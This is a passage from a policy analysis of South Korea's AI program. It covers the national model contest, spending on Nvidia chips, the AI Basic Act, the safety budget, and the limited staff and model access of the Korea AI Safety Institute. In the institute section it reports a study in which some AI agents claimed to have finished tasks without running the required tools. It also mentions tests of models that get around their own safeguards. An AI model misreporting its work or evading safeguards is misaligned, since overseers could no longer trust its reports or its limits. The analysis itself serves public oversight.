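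Motif appealed, but by 11 September the ministry had rejected the appeal and promised to give its reasons later, according to a headline listed with 이 (2026), *[일문일답] 독파모 끝까지 간다…"프론티어 AI 사업 별도 추진"*. Kan and colleagues fear that Motif may now have to leave Korea to find money and chips. This fear is speculative, but they also estimate that Motif 3 cost only about $15 million in computing, including experiments, so the state could have kept supporting the company for very little money.

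### A contest with moving rules

By August the ministry was also reconsidering the format. *'국가대표 AI' 선발전, 또 바뀐다?* (유, 2026) reports that the ministry had already added a team and changed the scoring, and now doubted that a competition among Korean companies could produce a winner against the world's best. Other critics had complained that the contest was slow and spread scarce GPUs over too many companies.

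Ryu told reporters on 2 October that the rethink began in April, when the US company Anthropic unveiled its model Claude Mythos Preview. Companies and experts consulted over the next two months agreed that competition had reached a new level. The ministry concluded that the contest was too small a response, which led to the separate frontier project in the 2027 budget. Ryu's briefing left reporters unsure whether the contest would continue, so the ministry issued a clarification the same night. The three teams will work until the end of January 2027, and the ministry will pick the final two in February. Both will get the fourth stage of support, as originally planned.

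The ministry says it always described the contest as a game with a moving target, and that it must be able to justify each change. That is a reasonable argument for changing the target, since a standard fixed in mid-2025 would now be badly out of date. It is less convincing about the prize, because in October, with the third round already under way, Ryu could not say what advantage the final two would have in the frontier project, which will also be open to companies outside the contest. He did say the ministry would ask teams to confirm in writing that they had understood the next criteria. The contest's record so far supports complaints about unpredictable rules better than complaints that the state dictates how companies build their models.

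### The state as developer and customer

The state does build AI itself in a small part of the program. In July 2026 the science ministry set up a unit under Kim Se-woong, a former vice president of Kakao, to develop public AI services with its own staff. The ministry wanted to improve services and administration without always contracting the work out.

The unit advertised 26 specialist posts. Eleven people passed and four of them withdrew, leaving seven it expects to hire, according to 서 (2026), in *[단독] "개발자도 안 뽑히고 사업도 중복"…야당, AI혁신추진단 내년 예산 전액 삭감 추진*. Pay is the obvious reason for the shortfall. The normal salary limit for 23 of the posts is below 100 million won, while AI developers with more than 12 years' experience averaged about 107 million in early 2025, and some at large companies make 200 million with bonuses.

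Kim Jang-gyeom, a People Power Party lawmaker, called the unit a waste of taxes and wanted the ministry to coordinate AI projects instead of developing services. His party asked parliament to cut the unit's entire 2027 budget of 6.8 billion won. The National Assembly Budget Office had also found that the unit's work closely resembled the public agents planned for "AI for All", the free service that private consortia run. On 17 November, a budget subcommittee postponed the decision. 박 (2026), *과기정통부 내년 예산 29.7조 확정...AI에 9.4조 투입*, breaks down the ministry's final budget but does not list the unit separately, so it is unclear whether the unit kept its funding.

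The criticism of the unit is sound, but it applies to only a small part of the program. The unit's budget is less than 0.1% of the ministry's AI spending. The government has proposed 250 billion won, about 37 times the unit's budget, for AI for All, under which it pays companies to do the work.

The startup head Kim Dong-hwan and the computer scientist Ko Byoung-chul told 김 that they want the state to create much more demand of this kind. The state would still be picking companies if it bought from startups, but an agency that uses a product every day learns more about how usable it is than a panel does in a short test.

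### Nvidia and the Korean chipmakers

Korean models run mostly on American chips. The ministry raised its GPU support for the contest from about 768 Nvidia B200s to about 1,000 for the second half of 2026. For 2027 it proposed spending 3.85 trillion won on 10,000 next-generation Nvidia GPUs of the Vera Rubin class, Seo reported. That is 41 percent of the ministry's AI budget. Adding the money for data and talent brings the total to almost exactly the 4.7 trillion won that the state plans to invest in the frontier project. If these are the same funds, as the match suggests, more than four-fifths of the state's investment in a Korean frontier model will pay for chips designed in the United States.

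Lee promised in his campaign to build an ecosystem around Korean AI chips. But in a 2024 survey by a state-affiliated institute, seven in ten Korean AI companies had no plans or intention to adopt neural processing units (NPUs), and 23.8 percent were considering it. The Asia Business Daily's *[To the New President] 100 Trillion Won for AI Investment?* quoted Cho Hyungkeun of Moreh, an AI computing software company, as saying that Korea first needed software to connect such chips to applications, or few companies would use them. Cho's company sells that kind of software, but Kan and colleagues also found that the Korean chipmakers Rebellions and FuriosaAI were behind Nvidia and AMD in software, availability and scale of use.

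The ministry has since given Korean chips some help. It credited Upstage in the August evaluation for working with FuriosaAI. Its 2027 budget includes about 0.8 trillion won for its share of the megaprojects, which covers developing and testing AI chips as well as data center technology and physical AI. That total is about a fifth of the planned Nvidia purchase. The NPUs Lee promised to support are for running trained models, so even if they succeed, Korean companies would still train their models on Nvidia's GPUs.

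### American models and the July agreements

On 24 July 2026, at an event in San Francisco that Lee attended, US companies including Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic made deals with Korean firms such as Samsung Electronics and SK hynix. A presidential official valued the partnerships at $950 billion, a total that does not separate what Korean companies will sell from what they will buy.

Lee defends such deals by arguing that foreign companies can depend on Korea too. He wants Korea to be "an irreplaceable country", and told Korean residents the next day that global industry already could not function without its semiconductor factories, The Korea Times reported. His argument has some merit, because Nvidia needs memory from SK hynix and customers other than a few giant US companies. But Kan and colleagues point out that the announcement of SK Telecom's new Nvidia-based data center mentions no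 guaranteed volumes or priority for Korea. They also believe that Nvidia has secured favorable memory prices from SK hynix. If so, being hard to replace has given the Korean side little bargaining advantage.

Korea could also lose access to foreign models. Kan and colleagues argue that this access depends on Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government, and they expect it to become more restricted. They say the US government temporarily banned Anthropic's model Fable 5, but they don't say when, on what legal basis or who lost access, so the claim is poor evidence of a threat to Korea in particular. OpenAI's decision to open its newest cybersecurity models to institutions in only two Asian countries is better evidence that access depends on permission, although Korea was one of the two. Foreign open models are only a partial substitute, since their developers can tighten the licenses or stop publishing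 models.

The government buys AI technology abroad but is also building a model at home. The science ministry says Korea needs one comparable to the world's leaders for national security and competitiveness, according to *과기부 내년 예산 29.6조원 역대 최대…AI 예산 9.4조로 84% 급증* (강, 2026). The two policies are compatible because a Korean model running on GPUs already in the country would keep working if an American company withdrew its service. Restrictions on chip exports would still delay that model's successor.

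Some in the industry would rather not compete on models. Hwang Rigeon, co-founder of the recruitment platform WantedLab, argued in June 2025 that it was more realistic to build useful AI services and sell them worldwide. That would probably earn money sooner, but it would leave Korea without a fallback. It is uncertain how good a fallback the contest can provide. In August Ryu said the gap between the teams' models and the world's best had narrowed, but his ministry had already decided the contest was too small to close it.

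## Whether promotion of AI crowds out safety

The science ministry promotes and regulates AI, and also oversees the Korea AI Safety Institute. Critics say the ministry puts so much into building AI that it leaves too little money, staff and legal authority for AI safety.

### The AI Basic Act and its enforcement

The AI Basic Act had support from both main parties when parliament passed it. Lee led the Democratic Party at the time, so he shares responsibility for the text with many others. His government alone wrote the decree that fills in the details, and it decides how strictly to enforce the law. The Act places these main duties on companies that develop AI or offer it in their products:

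- They must tell users in advance when a product relies on generative or high-impact AI, and must label AI-generated output. Deepfakes need a label that people can clearly recognize.
- Providers of high-impact AI, which can seriously affect people's safety or rights, must manage its risks, keep records, arrange human oversight and explain its results as far as technology allows.
- Developers of the most powerful models must find and reduce risks throughout a model's life and watch for safety incidents. The decree sets the threshold at 10²⁶ computing operations in training. When the Act took effect, officials said no existing model met the test.
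- Large foreign companies must appoint a representative in South Korea.

The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), for companies that fail to notify users, fail to appoint a representative or ignore an official order. A company that neglects its duties on high-impact AI is therefore ordered to comply first, and fined only if it disobeys. The government also promised not to impose fines for at least a year, until late January 2027 at the earliest. Hwang Jung-a had proposed a three-year delay. Even without any delay, fines this small would hardly worry a large company.

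Civil society groups including Minbyun called the rules nearly empty when the Act took effect. They pointed out that the "users" it protects are often hospitals, banks and employers that apply AI to other people, so a rejected job applicant, for example, doesn't count as a user. The groups also objected that the Act bans no kind of AI and that a company may escape the high-impact rules by having a person make the final decision. Their description is mostly accurate for remedies, though not for the labeling rules. Under the Act, people affected by AI should be able to get an explanation, but this is only a general principle, with no fine attached.

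Startups complained that the rules were vague and premature. Startup Alliance, a support group for young companies, surveyed 101 AI startups shortly before the Act took effect and found that 98 percent had no compliance system. The sample is small, and the result shows that companies were unprepared but not why. They may have found the rules unclear, or seen no need to hurry because the fines were low and the government was about to suspend them.

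Six months after the law took effect, companies still worried that the criteria for high-impact AI were vague, according to 이데일리's *AI기본법 시행 반년* (2026). In October the Federation of Korean Industries, which represents big business, asked for 19 changes. One of its objections was that AI used only inside a company faces the same rules as AI offered to customers, as 박 (2026) reported in *사내용 AI까지 규제?*. Civil society groups have the opposite complaint, that employers escape the law too easily. Both can be right if the law treats a company that builds its own tool differently from one that buys it, and that would be a good reason to revise that distinction.

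Lee responded on 22 January 2026, the day the Act took effect. He acknowledged the industry's concerns, told officials to listen to companies and wanted startups to get enough support to adapt. He said the government should make the most of the industry's potential while managing side effects in advance. His response was reasonable for startups but offered civil society groups nothing specific.

The changes to the Act since then have mostly promoted AI. Amendments in force since 21 July have public bodies consider AI products first when they buy, and provide help for people at a disadvantage in using AI. Another amendment requires projects that build training data with government money to share the data through a state data hub (이 (2026), in *과기부, AI기본법 개정안 통과*). In November the National AI Strategy Committee decided that ministries should amend existing laws, including the Basic Act, before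 proposing new ones, with a separate law for defense, which the Act leaves out (김 (2026), in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*). The promotional changes have become law first, though stricter rules may eventually follow, since a study group is already looking at AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own.

### The safety budget

The most quoted evidence against the government came from Lee Ju-hee, a Democratic Party lawmaker on the committee that oversees the science ministry. She obtained the ministry's own figures for 2027, which 박 (2026) reported in *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차*. The ministry planned to spend 6.149 trillion won on AI performance and infrastructure (model development, computing and data) and 27.4 billion won on safety and trust. The ratio is 224 to 1, up from 36 to 1 in 2024. In 2023 the ministry budgeted nothing for safety and trust.

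The total behind these figures is the 9.43 trillion won for AI in the ministry's 29.6 trillion won budget proposal. In September the ministry had given its AI total as 9.4211 trillion won, 9.7 billion less than Lee Ju-hee's figure. The difference hardly affects her argument, although it is larger than the Safety Institute's annual budget. About 3.25 trillion won falls in neither of her categories. The AI budget also pays for public AI services and education, so comparing safety with "everything else" would give a different ratio.

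Performance and infrastructure spending rose 116 percent from 2026, and safety spending rose 36 percent. Dividing the 2027 amounts by 2.16 and 1.36 gives the approximate 2026 amounts:

| | 2026, calculated | 2027, proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Performance and infrastructure | 2,850 billion won | 6,149 billion won |
| Safety and trust | 20.1 billion won | 27.4 billion won |
| Ratio | 141 to 1 | 224 to 1 |
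| Safety's share of the ministry's AI budget | 0.39% | 0.29% |

Funding for AI safety rose by about 7 billion won, but its share fell by a quarter. To keep pace with spending on performance and infrastructure, it would have had to reach 43.5 billion won, 16 billion more than it did. That difference is about 0.4 percent of what the ministry plans to spend on Nvidia chips in 2027. Restoring the 2024 ratio would take about 171 billion won.

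The 3.85 trillion won GPU order distorts the comparison, because safety spending need not rise by a fixed amount for every chip the state buys. Without that order, the ratio is about 84 to 1, still more than twice the 2024 figure. The trend Lee Ju-hee described is real, but her headline number exaggerates it.

A broader definition of safety would also make the ratio much less extreme. The 27.4 billion won covers safety tests, red-teaming (attacking a model on purpose to find its weaknesses), measures against deepfakes, and ethics and impact assessments, but it apparently leaves out most defense against hacking. Lee Hoon-ki, another Democratic Party lawmaker, found that the ministry's budget for responding to hacking equaled 1.6 percent of its AI budget in 2026, according to 강 (2026), in *과기정통부, AI 예산 5조…해킹 대응 예산은 고작 1.6%*. He meant this as a criticism, but 1.6 percent of more than 5 trillion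 won is over 80 billion, about four times what the ministry spent on safety and trust that year. The ministry's 2027 plans for AI technology also include tools that detect and block AI-driven attacks.

The safety budget grew, so these totals don't show crowding out in the sense of AI promotion taking money away from safety. They do show safety becoming a smaller share of the program. Whether that is harmful depends on how much testing and oversight the program needs, which the ratio doesn't measure. A few good evaluators may be enough to test a model that was very expensive to train, but they still need enough staff, computing power and access.

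A security project offers better evidence of direct competition for money. The Korea Internet & Security Agency had set up a center to manage software vulnerabilities, and the science ministry asked for money to run it in 2027, but the government left the operating costs out of its budget proposal. When Lee Ju-hee asked about this at the ministry's parliamentary audit on 6 October, science minister Bae Kyung-hoon said that finances were tight and other items had taken priority. He promised to seek the money if parliament took an interest, as 안 and 서 (2026) reported in *"AI 해킹 관련 센터 운영 예산 반영 안돼"*. Tight finances are hard to accept as an explanation in a year of record budget growth. But Bae did not say which items had taken priority, so they may have had nothing to do with AI promotion.

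Parliament added 81.5 billion won to the ministry's budget in December, but the published figures don't show whether the safety budget changed. The AI total stayed at 9.4 trillion won, a figure rounded to the nearest 100 billion, which could hide even a doubling of the safety budget. 박's breakdown of the final budget has no separate line for safety. Even if lawmakers had given the entire 81.5 billion to safety, the ratio would still be about 56 to 1.

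### The Korea AI Safety Institute

The institute opened in November 2024 inside ETRI, a state research institute for electronics and telecommunications. Its evaluation office has seven people, and one of them works on law and standards. The other six run AI models to find out whether they can help with cyberattacks, give out dangerous biological information or get around their own safeguards. Lee Jeong-heon, also of the Democratic Party, obtained the staff numbers, and his office compared them with those of other countries. 김 (2026) reported the comparison in *AI 위험 검증 강화하는 주요국…韓 안전 평가 인력 6명뿐*:

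| Country | Staff | Planned staff | Budget, billion won |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 6 technical evaluators | – | 8.9 |
| United States | 34 | 80 | About 23.2 |
| Japan | 31 | 60 in 2026, later about 200 | More than 80 |
| Britain | About 200 in all, more than 100 of them technical | – | About 121.6 |

These staff counts are not equivalent. In *'더도 말고 덜도 말고 딱 알맞은⋯' 정책 찾아야*, 정 (2026) reported that Lee Jeong-heon, at another audit in October, contrasted Korea's six evaluators with 200 people doing related work in Britain. But 200 is the British institute's entire staff. Its technical staff of more than 100 is a closer match, though some may do research instead of evaluations. The American and Japanese figures cover "related" staff, which may include managers and policy experts. South Korea is still clearly behind, but the gap is smaller than the comparison of six with 200 suggests.

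The budget comparison is fairer and also shows a large gap. Britain spends almost 14 times as much on its institute as South Korea does, with an economy about twice the size. The United States spends only 2.6 times as much, with a far larger economy, so South Korea spends more relative to the size of its economy. Japan, which increased its budget during the year, is a more awkward comparison for a government that wants South Korea to rank third in the world in AI.

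The institute has five GPU servers, two of them rented from a private cloud company. Lee Jeong-heon's office said these were too few to thoroughly test models with trillions of parameters. If each server has eight GPUs, a common number, the institute has 40. The ministry could give it 100 newer ones by setting aside 1 percent of the chips it plans to buy in 2027. Lee Jeong-heon also wants to amend the Basic Act so that the institute controls its own budget and hiring, because he believes its position inside ETRI makes it harder to recruit experts and evaluate models independently.

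The institute's director, Kim Myung-joo, described a different problem in a November interview for 김 (2026), *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다"*. Companies do not invite the institute to test a model just because it wants to. Kim wants access to new models before their release and thinks South Korea will need diplomacy and new rules to get it. The ministry or the institute had signed cooperation agreements with Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic by June. If Kim was still asking for access five months later, those agreements evidently had not secured general access.

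Kim also said that the institute cannot approve or stop a release. It supplies evidence, and companies and the government decide what to do with it. He has asked the government for a test facility, cut off from outside networks, that Korean companies could share. He also plans to open a website, possibly in early 2027, where people can report harm from AI. He cites as achievements the institute's safety tests for the national model contest and its checks on AI systems before Kakao and the National Assembly used them.

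Outsiders have had trouble judging this work because the institute published so little of it. In May 2026 it listed 42 models it had tested over 16 months and the topics of the tests, but gave no scores. In June it released its first detailed report, a joint study with Singapore's safety institute on whether AI agents leak private data. Agents that did their tasks well did not always handle the data safely, and some claimed to have finished work without running the necessary tools. The report identified the models only as A, B and C. Kim promised to publish as much as possible from then on unless the company involved refused, according to 이 (2026), in *'깜깜이' 평가 벗는다…AI안전연구소, 모델 성적표 공개 기조로*.

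That is real progress, but a company with a bad result has the most reason to refuse. Some in the industry suspected, without offering proof, that the institute had kept quiet partly to avoid exposing the gap between foreign models and those in the ministry's own contest. Still, the ministry sponsors the contest models and oversees the institute that tests them, so the suspicion will be hard to dispel while the results stay private.

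### Staff for high-impact AI

The ministry relies on the National Information Society Agency for much of the practical work on high-impact AI, such as guiding companies and supporting impact assessments. All eight people who handle this work at the agency also have other duties. Under the agency's plan, it makes up about 30 percent of their workload, as 최 (2026) reported in *고영향 AI 담당 8명 전원 겸직⋯NIA "증원 검토"*. If that share applies to each of them, they amount to 2.4 full-time staff for all high-impact fields, including hiring, lending, medicine and education.

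Kim Sun-min of the Rebuilding Korea Party raised the agency's staffing at its audit on 15 October. The agency's head, Kim Hyung-chul, acknowledged that staffing had been inadequate and said he would consider adding people. This is one of the better-supported criticisms of Lee's government, because it concerns enforcement rather than the text of the law. It should worry companies as well as civil society groups, because part-time staff will be slower to answer questions from companies that find the rules vague.

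### Which risks the critics mean

Most of the Korean criticism concerns people's rights, deepfakes and hacking. Civil society groups focus on unfair decisions about individuals. In the October audits, lawmakers spent much of their time on cyberattacks, after a series of breaches at financial companies. Critics raise loss of control over AI and its use for mass harm less often, usually as part of a wider argument about security.

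Bills to amend the Basic Act give a rough measure of this. 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지*, described eight that lawmakers proposed between late June and early August:

- Three would ease or clarify rules on training data and labels.
- Two would protect workers and children.
- One would tighten security when public bodies use AI.
- One would make companies set limits on what AI agents may do.
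- One, from Kim Sung-won of the People Power Party, would let the state designate and control models that could seriously endanger national security or public safety.

Only Kim Sung-won's bill deals mainly with catastrophic risk, though the bill on agents is related. The Safety Institute pays more attention to catastrophic risk than parliament does. Its tests cover biological risks and how agents behave when acting on their own, and Kim Myung-joo wants people to approve any action by an agent that would be hard to undo.

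The official budget category covers all these concerns, so some of its 27.4 billion won goes to deepfakes and ethics rather than loss of control. The institute's 8.9 billion won for 2026 is probably a better guide to what the state spends on testing for the worst dangers, though not all of it goes to such tests.

### The promised safety plan

The government has partly conceded the point about capacity. On 30 September the science ministry announced that it would draw up a national AI safety plan by December. Lee Jin-soo, the ministry's official in charge of AI policy, said the country had laid the foundations for balancing innovation and safety but now needed a stronger national response to the risks of advanced AI. When Lee Ju-hee asked at the 6 October audit whether the government was pressing only the accelerator, the ministry repeated that the plan was due in December, according to 이데일리's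 *與이주희 "AI 가속페달만 밟나" 질타…과기부, 12월 안전대책 발표(종합)* (2026).

The draft has three aims: a national system for managing AI safety, a better response to the most advanced AI, and safer AI in daily life. A council of about 25 people began work on it in October. *정부, AI 안전 종합계획 마련…12월 수립 목표* (김, 2026) lists the council's members as ministry officials, state institutes, Korean and foreign AI companies, industry associations, and experts in technology and law. The list includes no civil society group, so the people who object most to the Basic Act may have had little say in the plan.

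There was no sign of the plan by 5 December, although the ministry still had most of the month to meet its deadline. That day 박 (2026), in *AI안전포럼 7일 출범...국회서 민관 공동 대응 논의*, announced an AI safety forum that was to open at the National Assembly's library on 7 December. Lee Jin-soo was due to join the discussion, and an official from the Safety Institute was to speak about strengthening its evaluations. The announcement did not mention the plan. Because the 2027 budget has already passed, the ministry will have to use money it already has for any extra evaluators or computing power the plan calls for next year, unless parliament approves a supplementary budget.
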